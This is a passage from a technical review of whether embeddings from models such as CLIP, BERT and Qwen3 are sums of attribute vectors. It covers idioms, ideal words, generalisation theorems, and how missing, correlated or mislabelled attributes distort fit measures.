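For the colour phrases, Nagar and colleagues also compared the sum with rewordings of the phrase. With Google and Mistral, the embedding of "red ball" was closest to that of "red-colored ball". The sum of "red" and "ball" came next, ahead of "ball is red-colored" and well ahead of either word alone. With OpenAI, the sum was about as close as the rewordings. The rewordings help in interpreting a cosine because they show how much the embedding changes when the meaning stays the same.

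If the embeddings reflect meaning, addition should work better for compounds whose meaning people can easily work out from the parts. The correlation between the cosine and people's ratings was weak but positive for Google (0.28), OpenAI (0.23) and Mistral (0.22), and negative for BERT (−0.11).

Nagar and colleagues then invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough", that no model is likely to have seen. With Mistral, addition gave a cosine of 0.862 for these and 0.854 for real compounds. They conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture, not their training. That doesn't follow, because all the models were trained, and a model can learn in training to combine familiar parts in new ways. Repeating the experiment on an untrained copy of each model would test the claim more directly.

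The results for BERT also suggest that architecture is not the main obstacle to additivity. Nagar and colleagues used the original BERT, while the 2023 experiment embedded its 1,000 short sentences with SBERT, which has the same architecture but different training. SBERT's embeddings were largely additive, although the data and scores differ too much for a direct comparison.

The 625 phrases would suit the two-step test well because they form a complete grid. As with the 1,000 sentences, one could fit a vector for each adjective and noun and measure exactly how much of the variance comes from interaction between the two. Nagar and colleagues instead took the vectors for the separate words directly from the models.

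### Idioms in newer models

Wold, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Idiomaticity in Text Embedding Models with 𝜺-compositionality*, include some newer models, among them a 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3. They test how the embedding of a sentence changes when a synonym replaces one of its words. If $a$ and $b$ are the two words, $s_a$ and $s_b$ the sentences containing them, and $d$ the cosine distance between embeddings, then

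$$\varepsilon=\frac{d(s_a,s_b)}{d(a,b)}-1 .$$

In a sentence that uses "black box" figuratively, replacing "black" with "dark" destroys the idiom, while then replacing "dark" with "dim" only changes one odd phrase into another. If a model treats "black box" as a unit, the first change should produce a larger $\varepsilon$ than the second. Wold and colleagues compared such changes for 275 compounds in 825 sentences and measured how often changing the original phrase produced the larger $\varepsilon$, with 50% meaning no difference.

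| Model | Literal phrases | Partly idiomatic | Idiomatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| UAE | 44% | 61% | 61% |
| E5 | 42% | 61% | 70% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 73% | 79% |

All four models distinguish idioms from literal phrases to some degree. UAE and E5, two other sentence-embedding models, treat idiomatic and partly idiomatic phrases as units, but not literal ones. Qwen3 also treats literal phrases like "winter solstice" as units. Wold and colleagues suggest this may come from overfitting to common phrases.

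If sentence embeddings were exact sums of word vectors and $d$ were ordinary straight-line distance, replacing a word would move every sentence by the difference between the two word vectors, and $\varepsilon$ would always be 0. A larger change for idioms is a sign that the words interact, as they do in "hot dog". But the scores measure how consistently the effect appears rather than how much of the embedding it accounts for, so they can't be compared with the 30% for the simple sentences.

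Some of the effect may also be unrelated to meaning. Wold and colleagues note that idioms tend to be more frequent than the altered phrases, and that some of the replacements are poor. One changes "an acid test" to "an sour test", and another uses "apple" and "pear" as synonyms.

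## Results for image and caption embeddings

Researchers can easily fill a complete grid of attributes with images, because a computer can draw an object in every combination of shape, colour, size and position. They use such grids to test the additive claim for image embeddings, usually by measuring the explained share instead of running CCA.

Much of this work concerns CLIP, a model from OpenAI with one network for images and another for captions. Training moves each image's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from the embeddings of other captions.

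### Ideal words

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera et al., 2023) applied the additive model to CLIP's caption embeddings. On a complete grid, averages give the least-squares fit. The vector for "green" is the average embedding of all captions that contain "green", minus the average $u_0$ of the whole grid. Trager and colleagues call these vectors "ideal words". The ideal words for each attribute, such as colour, sum to zero, and this constraint makes them unique.

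Here is a small grid with invented embeddings:

| | red | blue | green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bike | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (6, 1) | (4, 1) |
| house | (2, 5) | (4, 5) | (6, 11) | (4, 7) |
| Average | (2, 3) | (4, 3) | (6, 6) | (4, 4) |

The ideal word for "green" is (6, 6) − (4, 4) = (2, 2), and the one for "house" is (0, 3). Adding both to $u_0$ gives (6, 9) for "green house", but its embedding is (6, 11). The other five captions are exactly additive, and extending their pattern to "green house" would give (6, 5). "Green house" is the exception because it can also mean a glass building for plants. Averaging spreads this interaction over the whole grid, so even the reconstruction of "red bike" is now slightly off, and the explained share is 87%.

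Trager and colleagues gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a green house", and the word "house" affected what "green" meant in the pictures. When they instead added ideal words computed from five colours and four objects, "green" meant the colour, as it does with most objects.

Ideal words were also used to label photographs by finding the closest caption. MIT-States has 28,175 possible attribute-object pairs, but only 360 ideal words. UT Zappos is a collection of shoes. The table shows how often CLIP got both the attribute and the object right.

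| Vectors compared with the image | MIT-States | UT Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| Captions naming both parts | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Captions naming one part each | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |

On MIT-States, the sums were more accurate than the caption embeddings they approximate, so the interactions they leave out apparently lowered accuracy overall. But these accuracies don't measure how much of the embeddings the sums explain.

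Averaging can also remove an unwanted attribute. CLIP was 87.6% accurate at telling blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, but 72.8% accurate for the worst combination of hair colour and gender. Averaging the captions over both genders raised accuracy for the worst combination to 83.9% but lowered overall accuracy to 85.5%.

### Why captions might be additive

CLIP models the probability that caption $x$ goes with image $y$ as proportional to $\exp(u_x\cdot v_y)$, where $u_x$ and $v_y$ are their embeddings. If $u_x$ is a sum of attribute vectors, this probability is a product with one factor per attribute. Trager and colleagues prove that caption embeddings are exactly additive if and only if the model treats the attributes as independent of each other given any image. The proof assumes that the image embeddings span the whole space.

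Real captions probably violate this condition, but classification requires only a weaker one. Suppose an image's most likely colour is the same whichever object the caption names, and its most likely object is the same whichever colour the caption names. Replacing the captions with sums of ideal words then does not change the chosen label. Sums can therefore classify images well even when they approximate the captions poorly.

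### Three requirements for generalisation

The theorem mentioned earlier, that reliable generalisation requires additive embeddings, comes from *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the 2026 paper by Uselis and colleagues. It assumes a fixed image model, $k$ yes-or-no attributes, one embedding per combination and a linear classifier for each attribute. The paper has three requirements:

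1. Divisibility: every combination of attributes has some region of the embedding space in which the classifiers would report it.
2. Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are right about all combinations.
3. Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, which the paper lists separately because it limits how few dimensions an embedding can have.

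The theorem covers two rules for which sets are permitted. One allows any set of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half of the total. The other allows a starting combination plus the $k$ combinations that differ from it in one attribute. With ten attributes, these sets contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations, respectively. With two attributes, both rules permit any three of the four combinations, so the requirements amount to a leave-one-out test for classifiers. An embedding that meets them must place the four combinations at the corners of a rectangle.

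### Why the four points form a rectangle

We return to the example of man, woman, king and queen. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual classification loss approaches the boundary with the widest gap on either side. This boundary crosses the shortest segment between the classes at its midpoint, at a right angle. We can scale the classifier's score so that items at one edge of the gap score 1 and items at the other edge score −1.

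When a classifier for "female" is trained on man, woman and king, woman is the only female item, so it lies at the edge of the gap between the classes and scores exactly 1. Each of the four items is alone in its class in one of the permitted training sets, and stability requires all these sets to produce the same classifier. Woman and queen therefore both score 1, and man and king both score −1. The same argument applies to "royal".

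In the set without queen, the shortest segment runs from some point between man and king to woman. In the set without king, it runs from man to some point between woman and queen. Both segments are the same vector because the classifier is the same. Following the first segment would lower the "royal" score if it started partway towards king, and following the second would raise the score if it ended partway towards queen. One vector can't do both, so each segment runs from man to woman.

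The other two permitted sets give the same vector from king to queen, so the embedding is additive. Adding this vector leaves the "royal" score unchanged, so this vector is at right angles to the "royal" vector.

The right angle matters because additivity alone isn't enough for these classifiers. If man is at (0, 0), woman at (1, 0), king at (1, 1) and queen at (2, 1), the four points form an exact parallelogram. A "female" classifier trained on man, woman and queen places its boundary where the first coordinate is 0.5, so it labels king as female. A linear function that gave woman and queen the same score would classify king correctly, but this classifier gives woman 1 and queen 3. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that additive embeddings with right angles between attributes meet all three requirements.

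### How many dimensions this takes

The paper proves that linear classifiers for $k$ attributes need at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each attribute has. For example, three yes-or-no attributes have eight combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few.

In practice, the number of dimensions needed depends on the training loss. When Uselis and colleagues optimised embeddings directly, one common loss needed about $k$ dimensions and another about $2k$. Restricting embeddings to length 1 added roughly one more dimension. CLIP's embeddings have at least 512 dimensions, which is enough for the handful of attributes in these experiments.

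### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to linear classifiers that have converged to the widest gap, and it requires them to succeed on every permitted training set. A real system usually has only one training set, and its classifiers may stop training before they converge or be trained with a penalty on large weights.

Accuracy without stability doesn't guarantee additivity. In one of the paper's examples, linear classifiers classify every combination correctly, but attribute vectors explain only 32% of the variance. The theorem also doesn't cover attributes with more than two values, which most of the paper's experiments use.

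### Twenty-eight models on three grids

Uselis and colleagues tested 28 pretrained models on three sets of images. The models include several versions of CLIP, Google's similar SigLIP, and Meta's DINO models, which learn from images without captions.

| Images | Attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal, computer-rendered animals | 4, including 68 animals and 64 backgrounds | 39,168 |
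| dSprites, simple coloured shapes | 6, including shape, size and position | 180,000 |
| MPI3D, photographs of objects on a robot arm | 7, including colour, shape and camera height | 64,800 |

Each combination of attributes has one image, so for the computer-drawn images, anything the sums don't explain must be interaction between attributes, as with the thousand sentences earlier. Some of this interaction may arise simply because a large animal hides more of the background than a small one.

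The paper first trains linear classifiers and keeps only the embedding directions they use. It then whitens the result, so that every remaining direction has equal variance, and computes the explained share. The share was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the pretrained models and between 0.12 and 0.42 for an untrained one.

After whitening, the explained share equals the sum of the squared canonical correlations divided by the number of directions kept. A share of 0.4 to 0.6 therefore implies a first canonical correlation of at least 0.63 to 0.77. The first correlation could be close to 1 if the embedding tracks some attributes much better than others, but the paper doesn't report canonical correlations. As in CCA, an attribute can count heavily in the whitened share even if it accounts for little of the embedding's variance, so the ordinary explained share, computed on the full embeddings, could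 be much lower.

Keeping only the classifiers' directions can also hide interactions. The earlier lookup table gives man, woman, king and queen an axis each. If the classifiers are trained on all four, they don't use the interaction direction, so this version of the explained share is 1. If they are trained on only three, it is 2/3. Uselis and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models: the share rose with the fraction of combinations used for training and jumped when that fraction approached 100%.

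In pretrained models, the directions for different attributes were also close to perpendicular. The absolute cosine between them averaged 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained model. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, so the attribute directions were further from perpendicular than random ones would be.

The unexplained part was spread over many directions, but that doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that it has no structure. Real interactions could also be spread widely, since the 68 animals and 64 backgrounds alone allow 4,221 independent interactions.

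### Accuracy on unseen combinations

To test generalisation, Uselis and colleagues trained the classifiers on 10% of the combinations and measured their accuracy on another 10%. On all three sets of images, models with a higher explained share were more accurate, though the trend flattened where accuracy was already near its maximum. An appendix mentions training on 90% of the combinations, but Uselis and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated the experiment with fractions from 0.1% to 99.9%. The paper plots the relationship but gives no correlation coefficient.

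The same trend appeared when CLIP's caption embeddings served as the classifiers, both on PUG-Animal and on 3,243 images described by an adjective and a noun. Both datasets are newer than the CLIP models and contain many odd combinations, so these combinations are less likely to have been in CLIP's training data. In the main experiment, "unseen" combinations were left out of the classifiers' training data but may have been in the image model's.

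The correlation doesn't show that additivity causes generalisation. The models differ in size, training data and method, and a better model may have more of both. Both measurements also depend on the same classifiers, which determine the directions used to calculate the explained share, so poor classifiers would tend to lower both numbers. The 2025 experiments described earlier varied the training data directly, but more data could have improved additivity and accuracy separately.

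The theorem's converse gives a reason to expect a causal effect, at least when embeddings are exactly additive and their components are at right angles. An experiment could test whether partial additivity also helps. On a complete grid, one can split each embedding into its additive part and its interaction, shrink the interaction by a chosen amount, and retrain the classifiers. If accuracy on unseen combinations rose as the interaction shrank, additivity would be the likely cause, since nothing else about the model would have changed.

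### Two objects in one picture

As with the green square and blue triangle earlier, a plain sum of attribute vectors can't distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) studied how CLIP handles such scenes by comparing sums of attribute vectors with sums of object vectors, where "red cube" has its own vector. The table shows the explained shares when the first and second objects have separate vectors.

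| Embeddings | Sum of two objects | Sum of their attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP captions | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| CLIP images | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Untrained caption network | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Untrained image network | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The 71% depends on separate vectors for the two objects, which already encode which attributes go together. Without these vectors, the share explained for images falls to 30%. The paper, however, describes the 71% as the share that a list of attributes alone explains.

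The part of CLIP's image embeddings that attributes don't explain is important for recognising objects. Subtracting the attribute vectors from the embeddings reduced accuracy at reading attributes from 94% to 5%, but accuracy at identifying objects only from 96% to 85%.

This part is also hard to predict for new objects. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from attributes, then tested them on scenes made of new objects. Given enough training data, the predicted embeddings identified the attributes more than 80% of the time, but for images they never identified the objects more than 20% of the time. The explained share can therefore be high even when predictions about which attributes belong together are very poor.

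Models trained from scratch on artificial scenes did learn to recognise new objects. With 400 possible objects, they had to see about half of them, and with 125,000, between 30% and 40%. Sums of attribute vectors failed to reproduce this ability. Adding a product of attribute vectors, multiplied coordinate by coordinate, worked much better:

$$u\approx\sum_{i,k}x_{k,c_{ik}}+\prod_{i,k}y_{i,k,c_{ik}} .$$

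Here $c_{ik}$ is the value of attribute $k$ for object $i$, and $x$ and $y$ are fitted vectors. Across about 500 models, those that fit this formula better also recognised new objects better.

Generalisation was associated with interactions between attributes here, whereas the theorem requires that there be no such interactions. The two results are compatible because the theorem is about recognising each attribute separately, while matching colours to shapes requires information about combinations.

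CLIP's difficulty seems to come partly from comparing captions with images. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear classifiers could predict a particular object's attributes from image embeddings alone or caption embeddings alone. A linear transformation of the caption embeddings made it easier to match captions to the right images.

### Building images from caption vectors

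Another approach rebuilds image embeddings using attribute vectors from captions. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that this can't fully succeed because image and caption embeddings have different geometries. Their method, GRACE, rotates the caption vectors and adds them with weights that it learns for each image or video. Training aims to keep each rebuilt embedding closest to its own original and to preserve the similarities between images, but it doesn't require the sum to equal the original embedding.

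A poor reconstruction from caption vectors is weak evidence against additivity, because an image embedding could be an exact sum of "green" and "house" vectors that differ from the caption vectors. Testing this requires fitting the vectors to the image embeddings, as the grid experiments do.

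## When attributes are missing, overlapping or badly defined

Every score in these tests depends on the attribute matrix as well as the embedding. The next table shows how much, using noise-free embeddings and attributes that are +1 for half of the items and −1 for the rest. Without noise, a low score must come from the choice of attributes or from mistakes in the labels. The attributes $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent unless the table gives a correlation.

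| Defect | Embedding | Labels in $A$ | Linearity score | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(a,\ c)$ | $a$ and $c$ | 1 | 1 |
| Missing attribute | $(a,\ c)$ | $a$ | 1 | 0.50 |
| Stand-in for a missing attribute | $c$ | $a$, which correlates at 0.8 with $c$ | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Missing attribute that overlaps with a listed one | $(a,\ c)$ | $a$, which correlates at 0.8 with $c$ | 1 | 0.82 |
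| Wrong labels | $a$ | $a$, with 10% of labels flipped | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Badly drawn attribute | $(a,\ c)$ | "$a$ or $c$" | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Missing interaction | $ab$ | $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| Too many columns | any that depends only on $a$ and $b$ | one per combination | 1 | 1 |

### Missing attributes

If the embedding is $(a, c)$ and the attribute list omits $c$, the first coordinate still gives $a$ exactly, so the linearity score is 1. The explained share is 1/2, because $c$ accounts for the other half of the variance. With nine unlisted attributes, each with the same variance as $a$, the explained share would be 1/10 and the linearity score would still be 1.

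The score for a known attribute $a$ drops only if no weighting of the embedding's coordinates can separate $a$ from the missing attribute $c$. For example, if the embedding had a single coordinate, $a+c$, the score for $a$ would be 0.71.

Missing attributes that correlate with listed ones are harder to notice. If a listed attribute $a$ and a missing attribute $c$ are both balanced and agree on 90% of items, they correlate at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An embedding that contains only $c$ then gives $a$ a score of 0.8, even though changing an item's $a$ without changing its $c$ would not change its embedding. This probably happens in the film embeddings, because gender can only have entered them through the ratings. It matters for the claim that gender is one of the parts that make up the embedding, but hardly matters for a privacy audit, since someone who can read $c$ can guess $a$ correctly 90% of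 the time.

If the embedding contains both attributes, the fitted vector for $a$ absorbs part of the vector for $c$. We can write $c=0.8a+e$, where $e$ is the part of $c$ that is uncorrelated with $a$. Then

$$(a,\ c)=a\,(1,\ 0.8)+e\,(0,\ 1),$$

so least squares gives $a$ the vector (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0). Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the general rule: the bias is the effect of the omitted variable times its slope in a regression on the included one. Here that is (0, 1) times 0.8.

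The overlap also makes the omission less visible, because the explained share rises from 0.50 to 0.82. Predictions fail for unusual items, like the 60-year-old student mentioned earlier. For an item with $a=1$ and $c=-1$, the prediction is (1, 0.8) but the true embedding is (1, −1). A held-out test won't reveal the problem if such items are as rare in the test data as in the training data. Subtracting the fitted vector to remove $a$ would also remove much of $c$.

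The remedy is to include $c$ in the fit, which requires labels for it. Fitting $a$ alone and then removing whatever in the predictions correlates with $c$ doesn't work, because that replaces $a$ with $a-0.8c$ but keeps the vector (1, 0.8), so $a$ still appears to affect the second coordinate. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a more general version of this for neural networks, where predictions can remain biased even when they are uncorrelated with the omitted variable.

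### Correlated attributes in trained networks

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied how often a correlated attribute is mistaken for the intended one. They trained linear classifiers to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, from the internal vectors of an image network. They then collected images without horses that the horse classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to separate these from other images without horses, so its training data contained no horses.

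Over all 148 objects, these second classifiers were 74% accurate at detecting the real object, compared with 81% for the standard ones and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two classifiers had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions of "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms. Much of the standard classifiers' accuracy therefore seems to come from things that accompany the object, such as a field or a fence. Some of the mistakes may have been cows, or horses that nobody had labelled, so the 74% probably isn't all due to background.

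Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier trained to find the widest gap between two classes can use a correlated attribute even when the intended one is sufficient. Suppose the first coordinate measures gender and the second profession. Two women are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two men at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates the women from the men, with a gap of 1 on either side of the boundary. Weighting both coordinates equally widens the gap to 1.41, because the two people nearest the first boundary have gender and profession values of the same sign. The classifier therefore uses profession even though doing so doesn't improve its accuracy.

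This affects attempts to delete an attribute. Removing the tilted direction moves the people at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the same point, which erases the difference between their professions. The other two end up at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so a classifier can still tell their genders apart. The repeated subtraction that *EXTRACT* tried on film viewers works in a similar way and may have the same side effects. In experiments with text models, Kumar and colleagues found that repeated removal destroyed more of the useful information as that information's correlation with the unwanted attribute increased. Eventually the main classifier did no better than chance.

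### Wrong labels

Suppose the embedding encodes $a$ perfectly, but an annotator flips 10% of the labels at random. The flawed column agrees with the true one on 90% of items, so it scores 0.8, the same as the stand-in attribute. We therefore can't tell from the score whether a column is a perfectly encoded attribute with some wrong labels or a different attribute that usually agrees with the encoded one. The fitted vector also shrinks to 0.8 of its true length, because the wrong labels bring the two groups' averages closer together.

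A second annotator can help to separate the two explanations. If each annotator's labels correlate at 0.8 with the true attribute and their mistakes are independent, the two sets of labels correlate at $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. The square root of this, 0.8, is the highest score that either set could achieve. If the annotators agreed perfectly, labelling mistakes could not explain a score of 0.8 unless both annotators made the same ones.

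Rare attributes are much more sensitive to labelling errors. If an attribute applies to 1% of items and only 1% of all labels are wrong, about half of the items labelled as having it don't have it, and the score for a perfectly encoded attribute falls to 0.70. Many suffixes and dialogue labels are rare, so even a small error rate could lower their scores a lot.

Errors in one attribute's column can also create a vector for another attribute. Suppose the embedding contains only $a$, that $b$ correlates with it at 0.8, and that 10% of the labels for $a$ are wrong but those for $b$ are right. Least squares then gives both attributes a vector of 0.49, whereas with correct labels it would give $a$ a vector of 1 and $b$ a vector of 0. This happens because $b$ helps predict the true value of $a$ when the labels for $a$ are unreliable. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the embedding contains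 both attributes.

### Badly drawn attributes

A label can be accurate and still divide the items in an unhelpful way. Suppose $a$ means that a viewer owns a cat, $c$ that the viewer owns a dog, and the only available label is "has a pet". With +1 for yes and −1 for no, this label is

$$\frac{1+a+c-ac}{2}.$$

The label "has a pet" contains the product $ac$, which the embedding $(a, c)$ does not. Weighted sums of the coordinates can reproduce only the label's $a$ and $c$ terms, which make up 2/3 of its variance, so the canonical correlation is $\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.816$. Knowing whether someone has a pet explains only 1/3 of the variance of the embeddings. Both values are below 1 because of the interaction in the label, even though the embedding is exactly additive. Replacing "has a pet" with separate columns for cats and dogs brings both measures back to 1.

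Tsvetkov and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their tests of word vectors. Their categories of meaning and grammar are coarse and don't exactly match what a later task needs, so they say the tests check a "necessary (but possibly not sufficient)" set of properties.

### Missing interactions and too many columns

The product $ab$ is +1 when $a$ and $b$ agree and −1 when they don't. An embedding that consists only of $ab$ scores 0 against $a$ and $b$, because neither one alone predicts whether they agree. If we add a column for $ab$ to the attributes, the score rises to 1.

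A missing interaction is therefore, mathematically, a missing column. If someone had started with the columns $a$ and $ab$ ("agreement"), $b$ would be the interaction, since multiplying $a$ by $ab$ gives $b$. Whether part of an embedding counts as an attribute or an interaction depends on the starting list of attributes.

If we add every possible interaction to avoid the problem, we learn nothing from a perfect fit. Two yes-or-no attributes have four combinations, and the model has four columns (a constant, $a$, $b$ and $ab$), so it can reproduce any four averages exactly, even random ones. Leaving out one combination then removes all the evidence about its interaction, as with the 14 groups of film viewers.

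Overlapping attributes can leave too few combinations to test additivity. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of "black" and "dark colour", where the first implies the second. An animal can be black and dark, dark but not black, or neither, but it can't be black without being dark. A constant and two attribute vectors can fit any three average embeddings exactly, so this pair can't test additivity by itself.

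### How complete a list can be

Studies that explain a network's decisions in terms of attributes face the same problem of missing ones. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a completeness score:

$$\eta=\frac{\text{best accuracy using only the attributes}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}-\text{chance}} .$$

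The analyst computes how strongly each attribute appears in the network's internal vectors, then fits the function that best recovers the model's answers from these strengths. The function can be non-linear, and the experiments used a small neural network. Interactions between listed attributes therefore don't lower the score, but missing information does.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose answer depends on whether an odd or even number of $m$ independent attributes are present. Completeness is 1 with all $m$ attributes but drops to 0 if any one is missing, because the others then don't help predict the answer. With two attributes, this is the $ab$ example. Yeh and colleagues also warn that a list of ten attributes can be far from complete even if each one seems important on its own.

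Some models first predict attributes from an image and then use them to give an answer, such as a bird's species. Espinosa Zarlenga defines a list of attributes as complete if, once they are known, the image contains no further information about the species. In tests on bird photographs, shortening the list reduced accuracy most in models that restricted the predicted attributes to what their labels mean. Other models did better partly because a prediction for one attribute also carried information about unlisted ones. This "leakage" resembles the fitted vector for $a$ absorbing part of $c$, except that leakage can be useful.

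Complete lists of attributes are probably rare. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that labelling is expensive and that nobody can foresee every attribute a later task will need. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also treats incomplete lists as the realistic case. According to *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods for finding attributes in networks, it is unclear how to make a list complete with human labels, because one would have to know which attributes are still missing.

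A list of attributes is also easier to complete for a task than for an embedding. Twenty attributes may be enough to identify a bird's species, but the embedding of its photo also reflects the branch, the weather and the camera angle. A list is complete for the embedding only if all items with the same labels have the same embedding.

### What the dialogue labels describe

Several of these defects can occur together, as the sentence tests show. The labels in these tests are slots from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. A slot is a piece of information that a service needs, such as a film genre or a theatre's name. Each service has its own list of slots, according to *The SPPD System for Schema Guided Dialogue State Tracking Challenge* (2020), which describes a system built for this dataset.

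The slots can therefore reveal the topic of the conversation. A request with "theater name" and "genre" is almost certainly about films, and its embedding probably reflects that. Since the table has no "films" column, the vectors for "theater name" and "genre" also capture whatever requests about films have in common. Adding a topic column does not easily solve this omitted-attribute problem, because a slot that occurs in only one topic implies that topic.

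The label combinations suggest that topics matter a great deal. Sets of three or four labels out of 47 could form about 195,000 combinations, but only 90 occur. *SGD-QA* (2021), another paper on the dataset, reports that the full dataset has 45 services in 20 domains, such as films or travel. If the 90 combinations were spread evenly over 20 domains, each domain would have four or five. Getting only the domain right could then often be enough to place the right combination among a prediction's five nearest candidates, so the retrieval scores of 0.52 to 0.59 are compatible with embeddings that mostly reflect topic.

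An easy way to check this is to replace the 47 labels with a single label for the domain and repeat the test. If Hits@5 stayed about the same, the individual slots would be contributing little. One could also count a prediction as correct only if it is closer to the right combination than to any other from the same domain.

Labels can also leave out information that a sentence implies but doesn't state. If a request names a well-known theatre but no city, the "location" column is 0, but the embedding may well reflect the city. Different services can also have similar slots, so two columns may describe nearly the same thing under different names.

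Another possible source of error is the dataset's running record of each conversation, which includes slots from earlier turns. If any labels came from this record, they would describe information that the sentence doesn't contain.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that human categories can involve "latent or poorly defined components", and that a failed reconstruction may be due to non-linearity, missing components or incomplete representations. They also suggest that labelling errors such as the theatre names helped make Hits@5 fluctuate across layers and training stages. That seems less convincing, because the labels were the same every time. The errors could have this effect only if some layers inferred the location from the theatre's name and others didn't. With only 90 groups, chance is a simpler explanation.

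### Telling a missing attribute from an interaction

When a sum of attribute vectors leaves part of the embedding unexplained, it helps to compare items with identical labels. Any difference between two such items must come from an unlisted attribute, a wrong label or noise, because an interaction between the listed attributes would be the same for both.

Let $\bar u_g$ be the average embedding of the items with combination $g$, and $\hat u_g$ the additive model's prediction for it. If the table has a constant column and the fit uses all items, the total variation splits into three parts:

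$$\sum_i\|u_i-\bar u\|^2=\sum_i\|\hat u_{g(i)}-\bar u\|^2+\sum_i\|\bar u_{g(i)}-\hat u_{g(i)}\|^2+\sum_i\|u_i-\bar u_{g(i)}\|^2 .$$

The variance of the embeddings has three parts: the variance that sums of attribute effects explain, the variance between attribute combinations that the sums miss (lack of fit), and the variance within combinations. For an embedding $(a,\ b,\ ab,\ c)$ with labels for only $a$ and $b$, these parts are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the total. No function of the two labels can explain more than 3/4 of the variance, and a sum with an interaction term reaches that limit. Explaining the remaining 1/4 requires a label for $c$.

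Averaging the embeddings within each combination before the test hides the third part, so an analyst should report it separately.

The averages of small groups never fit perfectly, so some lack of fit is normal. With $q$ items, $G$ combinations and $p$ independent columns, we can compare the two kinds of misfit:

$$F=\frac{\text{lack of fit}/(G-p)}{\text{spread within combinations}/(q-G)} .$$

If the additive model is right and any unlisted content is independent of the labels, this ratio should be close to 1. A much larger value means the averages differ from the sums by more than the spread within groups would produce by chance. The usual tables for judging such ratios assume a single outcome, so resampling is a safer way to estimate the chance level for hundreds of correlated coordinates.

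Even a large ratio doesn't prove that there is an interaction. Suppose the embedding is $(a,\ b,\ c)$, which is exactly additive, and nobody has listed $c$. Let $c$ be +1 for 80% of items where $a$ and $b$ agree and for 20% of items where they don't. Then $c$ is uncorrelated with $a$ and with $b$, but its average in each combination is $0.6ab$. The averages of the embeddings are

$$(a,\ b,\ 0.6ab),$$

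exactly what an interaction would produce. An extra column for $ab$ raises the explained share from 67% to 79%.

Leaving out an attribute can easily hide additive structure in people's embeddings. Suppose viewers with small children watch more cartoons, and in a sample aged 25 to 44, most mothers of small children are in the younger half and most fathers of small children are in the older half. If the analysis includes only gender and age, the average embeddings would suggest that age affects men's and women's tastes differently, even if each viewer's embedding is a sum of vectors for gender, age and having small children.

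The best solution is to label the suspected attribute. In the example, including $c$ in the fit reduces the vector for $ab$ to zero. If labels aren't available, the distribution of embeddings within each combination may help. The unlisted attribute splits every combination into the same two clusters, and only their proportions change, from 80:20 to 20:80. An interaction would move the clusters themselves. This difference is clear when the missing attribute is a yes-or-no property, but not when it varies smoothly.

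The held-out test of an added interaction column, described earlier, can't answer the question either. The apparent interaction due to small children would pass that test, because the pattern holds throughout the sample. The interaction might fail in a new sample from a country where people have children at a different age.

There are also too many possible interactions to estimate them all. The 47 dialogue labels form 1,081 pairs, but the data contain only 90 combinations. An analyst would have to choose a few plausible pairs in advance, or choose them using one part of the data and test them on another.

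Experiments like the one with the thousand artificial sentences avoid most of these problems, because no unlisted attribute can vary along with $a$ and $b$ if everything else stays fixed.

### Idioms as candidate interactions

An idiom like "hot dog" would fit the additive model only if "hot" added the same thing to it as to "hot soup" and "hot day". Guo and colleagues also mention phrasal verbs like "give up" and sarcastic remarks like "Great job, you broke it again".

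Some models treat common idioms as single words. Giving "hot dog" its own column is similarly reasonable if the column helps to predict the embeddings of other sentences, such as ones about a hot dog stand or a hot dog with mustard. If the phrase occurs only once in the data, the column fits that sentence perfectly but can't help to predict any others.

A poor fit for "hot dog" also isn't enough to show that the model has learned the idiom, because every phrase deviates somewhat from the sum of its words. To show that, the deviation should be larger for "hot dog" than for "hot cat" or "warm dog", and preferably in the direction of words for food. If the model's embedding of "hot dog" equaled the sum, it would be additive but wouldn't represent what the phrase means.

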